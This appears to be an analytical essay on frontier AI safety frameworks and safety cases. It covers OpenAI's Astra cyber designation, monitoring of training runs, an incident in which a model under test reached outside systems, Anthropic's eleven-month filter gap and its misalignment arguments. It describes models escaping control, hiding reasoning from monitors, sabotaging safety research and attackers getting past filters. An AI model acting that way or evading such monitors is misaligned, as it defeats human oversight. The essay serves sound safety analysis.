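| Google DeepMind: critical capability level | Early-warning tests and a wider assessment of the model | A safety case before external launch, and before large internal use for advanced AI research | Risk at "manageable levels" |
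| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic's reasoning in a Risk Report; no fixed test | ASL-3 protections or better | A "strong argument", which Anthropic expects to meet but doesn't guarantee |
| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | As above | Protections of at least ASL-3 strength for more uses | A "strong argument", recommended to the industry |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | As above, mainly the measured pace of progress | Logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, better security and outside review | A "strong argument" to "very high evidentiary standards", recommended to the industry |

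### When a developer cannot rule it out

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Under that rule a model could need stronger safeguards even if no test had shown it to be dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, which include filters against weapons-related requests and stronger security against theft. It had not determined that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse websites and carry out tasks, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

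OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its top capability level, Critical, with Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI tightened security, extended its monitoring and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

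The confirmation came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of building exploits for known flaws. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than the company's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it took over a computer through a hardened browser, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

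These examples are impressive, but they cover only a few systems, and the first condition for Critical requires "many", so OpenAI had arguably not published proof that Astra met the definition. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, safeguards still apply, because a gap in the evidence counts in favour of them. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, Astra would have spent another 25 days under weaker controls.

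An invented example shows how far the rule shifts the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is 50 points on a test with a margin of error of 8. If the developer adds safeguards only once the test shows that the model has crossed the threshold, they start at a measured score of 58. If the developer adds them unless the test shows that the model is below the threshold, they start at 42. With a cheaper, careless test whose margin of error is 15, those scores become 65 and 35. The developer therefore gains from testing badly under the first rule, but has a reason to pay for a better test under the second.

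But companies don't apply the second rule everywhere. OpenAI's framework has no general version of it. The nearest equivalents are a promise to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and extra controls for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" only "if we conclude" that it crosses the threshold for AI research. Mandatory outside review of heavily redacted reports and several promises to delay development depend on that conclusion. In August, Anthropic admitted that its pace might have more than doubled. Under the reasoning it used to release Claude Opus 4, that would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed. The wording for AI research did not require this, although METR reviewed the August report anyway.

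The rule also does not settle what should happen after the designation. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified Critical safeguards, yet some work on Astra continued under the stricter controls. This was consistent with the framework only if those controls were the safeguards it required OpenAI to specify. Two later papers show that OpenAI was still deciding what evidence a Critical model needs when it already had one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first announcement, still described the framework's update as future work and said that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond" the existing one. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents should be written before any frontier reinforcement learning run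 continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

### What "sufficiently minimize" commits a company to

The most damaging criticism of the thresholds is that a company can comply with them using almost any safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, points out that the standard for High models is only that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The same phrase could apply to any dangerous capability, so it doesn't specify how much assurance a particular one requires. The review also finds the thresholds vague. The biological one could refer to a model that enables one in 10,000 novices to make a weapon or one that enables all of them.

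OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the same version as having "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means. This is partly justified, because staff must choose a measure of how well each safeguard works, set a level it has to reach and report the remaining risk. But OpenAI chooses the levels itself, and nothing ties them to a tolerable amount of harm. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 per cent for the previous model. Attackers would not necessarily succeed with the remaining 8.5 per cent, because other filters and monitors back up the refusals. Still, a reader can't tell from the framework whether 91.5 per cent was enough, or whether 80 per cent would have been too low.

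Anthropic says in its defence that the field is moving too quickly for anyone to specify the tests and safeguards in advance, and it would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. This is a convincing reason for not specifying methods yet, but a less convincing one for not setting targets. The owner of the pressure tank could decide how often a burst was tolerable before an engineer had designed the circuit, and an AI company could likewise say how much risk its safeguards may leave.

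The review also criticises OpenAI for treating its test results as a lower bound on ability without adding a safety buffer. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer, but the company removed it in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. Yet uncertainty about the size of the elicitation gap is a reason for a larger buffer, and a rough number would have been easier to check than the "informal estimates" that replaced it.

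### Moving the thresholds

Critics also complain that companies rewrite thresholds as their models approach them. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's record of changes. In 2024 the company downgraded one threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive online, to a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing but doesn't automatically require safeguards. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it excluded more kinds of malicious insider from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It added a threshold for AI research in 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and revised it again in February, April and July 2026. The July revision took effect a week before the cut-off date for the Risk Report in which Anthropic estimated that its acceleration was just under the limit.

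Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the February rewrite of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. Anthropic says the AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its repeated attempts to do so support this.

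Some revisions are clearly improvements, and some made the policies stricter. Anthropic later added a threshold for AI research, and Google DeepMind added one for manipulation. Even the critical review of OpenAI's framework supported the company's decision to drop persuasion. Revisions let companies correct early mistakes, so the useful question is whether a revision changes the result for a model the company already has. The July revision removed one way of crossing Anthropic's threshold. It may not have affected the August result, because the measured pace had risen and the dispute was about whether it had doubled. A developer could remove such doubts by classifying its latest model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

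### A few steps for a gradual risk

OpenAI's framework has only two levels in each field, High and Critical, although danger grows gradually. The company removed "low" and "medium" in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed a Critical one. Models released between those dates shared a single label while their abilities grew quickly. A threshold can also come too late. According to the critical review, the High threshold in cybersecurity is about automating attacks, although a model might make human hackers far more productive before it could replace them.

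Large steps also make small measurement errors matter more. If a score of 49 brings no new duties and a score of 51 brings months of work on safeguards, a developer has a strong incentive to justify a score of 49.

In OpenAI's defence, a framework sets only a minimum, and the company says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February without waiting for a new label. Google DeepMind's tracked levels are a more formal remedy, and Anthropic suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, to its own policy. Anthropic's Risk Reports go further because they can describe any amount of change. But they also weaken the main advantage of a threshold, which is that everyone can see when a company has to act. Risk can rise steadily over several reports without any one of them marking the point where the company must stop.

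### When rivals do less

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both address the possibility that a competitor has weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

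Suppose OpenAI's filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and the filter on a rival's equally capable model misses one in 20. Attackers can already use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that letting its own filter miss one in 25 would add little danger. OpenAI would still be more careful than the rival. The clause therefore stops companies from endlessly setting weaker safeguards than one another, but it lets safeguards become almost as weak as the weakest developer's.

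The critical review of OpenAI's framework partly defends the clause, because a company that has promised to announce when it lowers its safeguards may find it easier to admit that they are inadequate, which is better than lowering them in silence. But the reviewer doesn't trust OpenAI to keep its promise to maintain stronger safeguards than the rival.

Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. It makes no firm promise for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that led it to rewrite the policy, though it says it might pause anyway. If it went ahead because others were adding to the risk regardless, it would have to publish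 an analysis of the competition, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve.

Thresholds shared by all companies would make these clauses less necessary. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed some in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer should also have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

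The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each word (strictly, each token) that actually comes next in a text of N tokens, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in three, perplexity falls to 3, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from learning to predict, and that other techniques mainly make use of it. Perplexity has advantages as a shared standard because it changes smoothly and, unlike a benchmark of hacking puzzles, doesn't run out of hard tasks.

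But two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what an attacker could do with them, because they may differ in their further training and tools. Perplexity is also a poor measure for the first proposed threshold. It indicates how capable a model is, but monitoring depends on whether people can follow the model's reasoning and actions, and a developer would need separate evidence for that.

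Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh on the second principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But OpenAI's framework already requires the company to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it releases a High model. The proposal adds that competitors would accept the same requirement, which they can't do until someone proposes a level.

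## How tools, access and permissions change the evidence needed

A company's capability threshold classifies a model regardless of where it runs. A model that OpenAI rates High in cybersecurity has the same rating on an isolated test machine as in a public product with a web browser, although it could do far more damage with the browser. A safety case covers one stated setting, so the same model may need a different argument for each setting.

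Sharkey and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of capability to show how context affects what a model can do. A model's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances it needed. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those affordances to get more. For example, a model that can't add large numbers may be able to find a calculator online and use it.

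Suppose a company gives a model a junior bookkeeper's account, which can read the ledger and send email but can't make payments. The model may know a great deal about fraud, but it can't move money directly. It could still email the IT help desk, pose as the finance director and ask for a new password. If the help desk sent one, the model could then make payments.

To find the reachable capabilities, an engineer can list the model's affordances, work out what it could do with them, and look for any action that would gain it another affordance. The engineer adds that affordance to the list and repeats the process until a round adds nothing. The safety case has to cover the final list. A weak model with an email account may gain nothing in the first round because its emails persuade nobody, while a stronger model with the same account might gain new affordances over several rounds. A rule for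 setting the tier therefore needs to consider both capability and permissions, just as MIL-STD-882E combines severity with the software's degree of control.

### What each feature of the setting changes

Once a system has network access, its safety case can no longer rely on the system being isolated, as happened when the law firm's offline summariser became an agent. Even a tool that seems only to read can send information out, because a search query might contain a client's name.

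The permissions attached to a model's credentials can limit how much money it can lose. If an account can pay out at most $500 a day and someone checks the payments every week, the model can lose the company at most $3,500 before anyone notices. The developer has to show that the bank enforces the daily limit and that the weekly check happens, but needs no evidence about the model. The $3,500 maximum no longer holds if the model can use the same credentials to raise the daily limit.

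Longer runs give a model more chances to go wrong. If each action has an independent one in 10,000 chance of being a serious breach, a task of 20 actions has a 0.2 per cent chance of including one, and a task of 5,000 actions has a 39 per cent chance. The risk may be higher for real agents, because an agent that meets an obstacle can keep trying ways round it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long tasks, they saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole runs, which can catch a harmful series of steps even if each step looks harmless. It then restored limited access.

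Running more copies of a model also increases the testing needed. Suppose a developer wants at most a 1 per cent chance of any serious failure across N runs. The chance of failure in each run must then be at most about 1 in 100N, and by the 3/n rule, showing this takes 300N test runs without a serious failure. That is 300,000 tests for a thousand runs and 300 million for a million. Large-scale use therefore soon requires the developer to rely on something other than testing single runs, such as a spending limit shared by all the copies. Copies also have the same faults, so a hidden instruction that misleads one will probably mislead the rest.

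How good the misuse safeguards must be depends on who can use the system. Suppose one user in 10,000 wants to do harm and makes 50 attempts, and a filter misses one attempt in 1,000. A public service with a million users would have 100 attackers and about five successful attempts. A service with 2,000 approved customers would have about a 1 per cent chance of one success, even if the approval process had kept no attackers out. The smaller service can use a weaker filter, but its developer has to show that strangers can't steal or borrow an approved account. OpenAI restricted access in this way for Astra, the model it designated Critical in cybersecurity, by limiting its most powerful cyber tools to some users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company accepted that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities.

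Finally, a developer that can withdraw a model can afford some mistakes, provided that

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to serious harm

If a model gives subtly bad advice, the harm may build up over weeks, and a developer could withdraw the model after reading complaints. Knight Capital's faulty trading code did its damage in 45 minutes, so a weekly review of complaints would have come too late to prevent it.

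### When anyone can download the model

When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the numbers set in training, and anyone can download and run the model. Users can then connect any tools, run as many copies as they can pay for and keep them running for as long as they like. They can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. Someone will be able to supply almost any affordance, so the developer has to assume that an attacker will be able to use all of the model's absolute capabilities.

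Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure this worst case by retraining the model in two ways, as a malicious user might. The first was further reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Researchers rewarded the model only for being helpful, which removed its refusals without reducing its abilities.

In the second, they tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They collected training material from each field and trained the model to use tools such as a web browser and a command line. They also added supporting software and let the model attempt a problem several times, then kept the best or most common answer. Overall, the retrained models did worse on OpenAI's internal tests than o3, which OpenAI offered only as a service. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. If that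 judgment was right, the retrained models should be below the threshold too.

This is a much better inability argument than one based on the model as released, because the developer has done some of the attacker's work and measured the result. But OpenAI's result is only a minimum for what others could achieve, and they have no time limit for improving on it. In the invented example of a test with a threshold of 50 per cent, the highest passing score was 24 when the developer allowed 10 points for poor elicitation and 8 for growth before the next test. Suppose retraining cuts the elicitation allowance to 5 points, but better tools will add 4 points a year for the five years that people are likely to use the model. The highest passing score then falls to 18.

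The researchers also compared the retrained models with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, to estimate how much danger the release would add beyond that from models attackers already had. This comparison is reasonable for a single release but can mislead over several. If every developer may release a model that scores three points more than the best one available, ten successive releases will raise the best score by 30 points, although each adds only three.

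### One model in four settings

Suppose a model can break into an ordinary company's network without help but fails against hardened targets. Its developer considers using it in four settings without changing the weights.

| Setting | Main claims the safety case needs | Claims it can drop |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test machine, with refusals and filters off | The isolation would hold against a model this good at hacking. Staff could stop a run that got out. Nobody could steal the weights. | The model refuses harmful requests. Filters catch misuse. |
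| Internal coding agent with network access and staff credentials | The model rarely exceeds its instructions. Monitors would catch it in time if it did. Its credentials can't reach the monitors or the weights. | Filters withstand anonymous attackers. |
| Public service with a web browser and a million users | Refusals and filters withstand persistent attackers. The company can find and ban them. Text on web pages can't take control of the model. Nobody could steal the weights. | The model would not misuse staff credentials, since it has none. |
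| Free download | Nobody could do unacceptable harm with the model, even after retraining it and adding tools, now or in later years. | All claims about refusals, filters, monitoring, theft and withdrawal. |

A tier based only on capability would require the same evidence in every row. The developer would waste effort testing filters that are turned off on the sealed machine, and might neglect the isolation, which the whole safety case depends on there.

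Wider access can also reduce the number of claims a developer must support. The free download requires only one, but that claim is the hardest to support, and for this model it is false. More evidence would not help, so the developer should keep the weights private. For a model that fails elementary hacking tasks even after determined retraining, the same claim might be easy to support. It would then cover hacking in the other three settings too, because a model that can't do something with every tool can't do it with fewer.

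OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's safeguards much as the first three rows do. During research, OpenAI relies on sandboxes, which are closed environments where software can run without affecting anything outside. It relies on alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and on protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. The company introduced separate safeguards for research after problems over the summer.

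### From release to development

Until 2026, companies wrote their safety rules mainly for when they released a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document it published in May 2026, still covered models the company had deployed externally and covered those it used internally only "in some cases".

In July 2026, an OpenAI model being tested with reduced safeguards reached outside systems. OpenAI calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, according to OpenAI. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives that security was inadequate, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time.

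Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, a model with the same abilities was safe enough in one setting and unsafe in another. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same point. OpenAI had treated its safeguards as adequate on 20 July, and a day later it described a test in which they were off. The evidence for those safeguards may have been good, but it applied to a product, and nobody had shown that the test environment was safe without them.

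In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. The company had focused monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest. Right after the incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while staff conducted smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and test the safeguards.

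OpenAI's new rules depend on both a model's capability and its affordances. If a model is at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring for any tool use, along with the strictest level of security. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI later extended this monitoring to customers' use of the model. These rules specify when a tool changes the requirements more precisely than the company's framework does. Their weakness is the fixed capability cut-off, because a model slightly less capable than Sol could still do a lot of damage with powerful credentials.

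The monitoring has several stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning across the whole run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the runs it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which overstates it. If the monitored runs used 40 per cent of a cluster, monitoring them would take another 8 per cent.

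It is less clear whether the response was fast enough. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour. By November OpenAI had removed some of the delay, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training took place without an internet connection, and a run would stop automatically if monitoring detected that the model had reached the internet anyway. After someone ordered a research job to stop, the model's output would cease within 35 seconds. The automatic stop matters more than the 35-second limit, because most of the hour was spent noticing the problem and deciding whether to pause.

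Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic maintained its safeguards prevent the sort of misaligned behaviour that might call for such a pause. But according to eWeek, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organisations' systems during evaluations. Evidence about how a model behaves in a finished product would not address the concern those incidents raise.

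### Safety cases for training

A safety case written just before release comes too late for a model that can cause harm while it is still learning. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, often with tools, and its abilities and propensities change, so an argument that was sound at the start of a run may be wrong by the middle. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety documents apply both before a run starts and before it continues. The company called them initial guidelines and was still working on a framework to formalize them.

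卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out what they contain. The argument has to cover three subjects:

- Alignment training: staff and automated agents look for faulty tasks that the model could pass by cheating, and track whether it changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- Containment: engineers secure both the sandbox and the research systems that run it, attack them continually to find weaknesses, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.
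- Monitoring: the system should catch as much of the known misbehaviour as possible, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Someone other than the author of the case then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent. The training team has to reply to it. The case goes next to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

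The dissent rule is the most useful of these. It could have turned the two employees' warnings into a document that the team had to answer before the tests went ahead. The individual vetoes are valuable because a majority can't outvote a worried head of safety, but they depend on senior people who face the same deadlines as everyone else. This provides less independence than the separate organisation that IEC 61508 requires at its highest level.

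The guidelines also do not specify how much risk would justify a veto. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticizes OpenAI for never publishing the standard its safeguards must meet before work on a Critical model can resume. It calls the framework's halt rule circular because OpenAI decides what would end the halt.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases should control the speed of AI development at all. He criticises schemes that stop a company only when it can't make a convincing case for deploying a model. He compares this to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. He adds that such schemes don't account for the risk that someone will steal a company's training methods and build a dangerous model elsewhere.

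OpenAI's guidelines partly address the first objection because they apply well before release, but they don't address the second, since a safety case for one training run can't show what a thief would do with the method. Westover also worries that blocking deployments gives companies a reason to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave. Safety cases for training could have the same effect if a bad result in a small test delayed a large run. Yet developers need those tests, because they can only find out what a model does with powerful tools by letting it use some. The best solution is probably to widen access in stages, with each stage providing evidence for the next, as OpenAI did when it held back its largest run and did smaller ones first.

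### What should reopen a case

A safety case depends on conditions that can change after it is written. If the developer records these conditions beside each claim, it will have to recheck only the claims that a change affects. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes two kinds of trigger for reviewing OpenAI's safety reports. Under EU rules, the company has to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It also has to revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The second kind is more important because a new tool can immediately make a safety case wrong.

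When a model gets a new tool, the engineer should repeat the search for reachable capabilities from the beginning, since a tool that looks harmless may supply the missing step to a dangerous capability. The engineer should also run new capability tests when the scaffolding improves. Scaffolding is the software that helps a model plan, keep notes and retry. The developer can easily miss improvements to it because outsiders may write them, and the developer's own system looks the same as before.

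Further training can change what a model is inclined to do without changing what it can do, as the retraining of gpt-oss showed. A developer that repeated only the capability tests would get the same scores and might conclude that the old safety case still held, even though the model no longer refused anything. The developer also has to repeat the tests of refusals and alignment.

Wider access can raise the risk without any change to the model. In the earlier example, opening the service from 2,000 customers to a million would raise the expected number of successful attacks 500-fold. The filter would still miss one attempt in 1,000, but that rate would no longer be low enough.

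New evidence should also reopen a safety case. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem, such as a security flaw, that undermines the case's argument. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace everything a misaligned model has contributed to, such as training data it wrote or answers it graded. If a model turns out to be misaligned, the safety cases for any models that learned from its work should be reviewed.

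Several small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose an office assistant can at first only read calendars, then over six months gains the ability to send invitations, read email, reply to it and approve expenses, one at a time. A reviewer who compares each version with the previous one may see nothing that justifies a new safety case, so reviewers should compare each version with the one the original case described. Boeing's engineers faced the same problem with the 737 MAX when they gave its flight-control software more authority than they had first assessed.

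## Evidence for a model that could cause serious harm

Once a model can cause serious harm, its developer has to show that the harm is still unlikely. If the danger is misuse, the developer argues that filters, bans and other measures will stop enough of the people who try (a safeguard argument). If the danger is misalignment, the developer argues that the model is trustworthy, that control measures would contain it, or both.

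These arguments are harder to support than the argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm. If a model fails every task even when testers try hard to make it succeed, it will probably fail for everyone, wherever it is used. But a filter that stops one group of determined testers may still fail against a more patient or inventive attacker. Good behaviour in tests has to predict what a model will do in situations that the testers didn't think of, or that the model can tell are real.

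The pass mark is also higher for a filter than for a capability test. A model that fails 95 of 100 dangerous tasks is fairly weak, but a filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests will let one through after about 20 attempts.

### From an attacker's effort to the remaining risk

A safeguard argument against misuse has to connect three quantities:

expected serious incidents = number of attackers × chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards × chance that this leads to serious harm

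The middle factor depends on how hard attackers try, so nobody can calculate it from the share of requests that a filter blocks. Suppose a filter misses 1 per cent of dangerous requests, and the developer has a 10 per cent chance of banning the account after each request it blocks. An attacker who keeps asking has about a 9 per cent chance of getting an answer before losing the account. With 20 accounts, the chance is about 85 per cent. If the chance of a ban after each blocked request were 50 per cent, those figures would fall to about 2 and 33 per cent with the same filter. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how reliably the developer bans attackers and how hard it is for attackers to open new accounts.

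Real attackers also learn from their failures, which is why developers hire red teams. If ten testers each spend 100 hours attacking a filter and never succeed, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about three successes per 1,000 hours for people of similar skill. At that rate, a criminal group that worked for 2,000 hours could still succeed about six times. One person might also find a trick that works on almost any request and publish it, letting others get past the filter with little effort. So the developer also has to show how quickly it would notice and block such a trick.

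The last factor usually helps the developer most, because one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. Suppose a project needs 30 separate answers and the attacker faces the filter that misses 1 per cent of attempts. The attacker would need about 3,000 attempts and, at the lower rate of bans, would lose almost 300 accounts. A filter that occasionally fails can therefore still make a long project impractical. That protection disappears if the attacker finds a trick that works every time, which is why Anthropic's recommendation to the industry concerns attackers who can reliably get round the safeguards.

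### Eleven months without a filter

All these calculations assume that requests reach the filter, but Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that many had not. The company first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web reported that from then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating fixed answers.

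The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the filters from both blocking messages and logging them, so nobody received a list of suspicious conversations to review. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers the filters were meant to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

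In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August it changed that rating to low, which ai.rud.is called a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The tests behind the February rating may have been sound for the public products, but they provided no evidence about a channel where the filter wasn't running.

A small gap in coverage can matter a great deal when a filter is good. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and one dangerous request in 1,000 goes through an unfiltered channel, the overall miss rate roughly doubles. This assumes that attackers choose channels at random, but an attacker who knew about the unfiltered channel would send every request through it.

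Anthropic afterwards had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything that people had typed into the platforms during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. This is reassuring about what happened if the check missed little, which the red-teamers' transcripts could help to measure. For example, if red-teamers had produced 500 harmful transcripts and the check flagged 378 of them, it caught about three-quarters. At that rate, it would have missed about 20 transcripts in addition to the 62 it flagged. The number missed could be higher, because someone hiding a real plot would probably write less obvious requests than a red-teamer.

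The wider remedy is to make coverage a separate claim in the safety case, with its own evidence. A developer can list every route anyone uses to reach the model, test each one with a harmless message that should trigger the filter, and compare the number of responses the model gives with the number the filter checks. That comparison would make a discrepancy of 133 million hard to miss. These checks cost far less than red-teaming, and without them the red team's results apply only to the routes it attacked.

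### Anthropic's case on misalignment

In the same Risk Report, Anthropic argues at length that Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 are unlikely to cause a catastrophe of their own accord. It considers eight ways a model could cause one, including deliberately doing poor safety research, planting flaws to help later models, escaping with a copy of its own weights and undermining decisions in major governments.

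Anthropic separates misalignment that it has reason to think exists from misalignment that it doesn't know about. It then splits the unknown sort in two. Pervasive misalignment would affect the model's behaviour across a broad range of inputs, so it ought to show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. In each case,

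risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × share of the harm that nothing prevents

Anthropic makes eight main claims to support low values for these terms. Several still depend on what the models, or the people who might tamper with them, cannot do.

| Claim | Kind of argument | Where inability comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability | This is an inability claim |
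| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Trustworthiness | Anthropic would have seen anything worse, if models can't hide it |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Trustworthiness | As for claim 2 |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Trustworthiness and inability | Models are not yet good enough to carry a catastrophic plan through |
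| 5. Catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 is likely to be mitigated | Safeguards | A model would need many attempts and could not hide them all |
| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Safeguards | Depends partly on claim 1 |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Completeness | None |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | People's skill and motives | People would struggle to plant a flaw without being noticed |

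Covert capabilities are the abilities a model would need to deliberately undermine its overseers without being noticed. Anthropic's evidence for claim 1 is that its models do badly in tests of reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving things out of what they write, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. Months without observed serious misbehaviour are good evidence that a model is trustworthy if it can't hide its misbehaviour, but show very little if it can. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 were false.

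Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of hidden pervasive misalignment is 1 per cent, that it would lead to an attempted catastrophe 10 per cent of the time, and that safeguards would fail to stop 30 per cent of attempts. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.03 per cent. Now suppose the model is good at hiding. The tests no longer rule out much, so the chance of misalignment might be 10 per cent, and the safeguards might miss 90 per cent of attempts. The risk rises to 0.9 per cent, 30 times as high, because one false claim has raised two of the three factors. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to claim 6, arguing that it is odd to expect Anthropic to catch the harm from pervasive misalignment it has already failed to detect.

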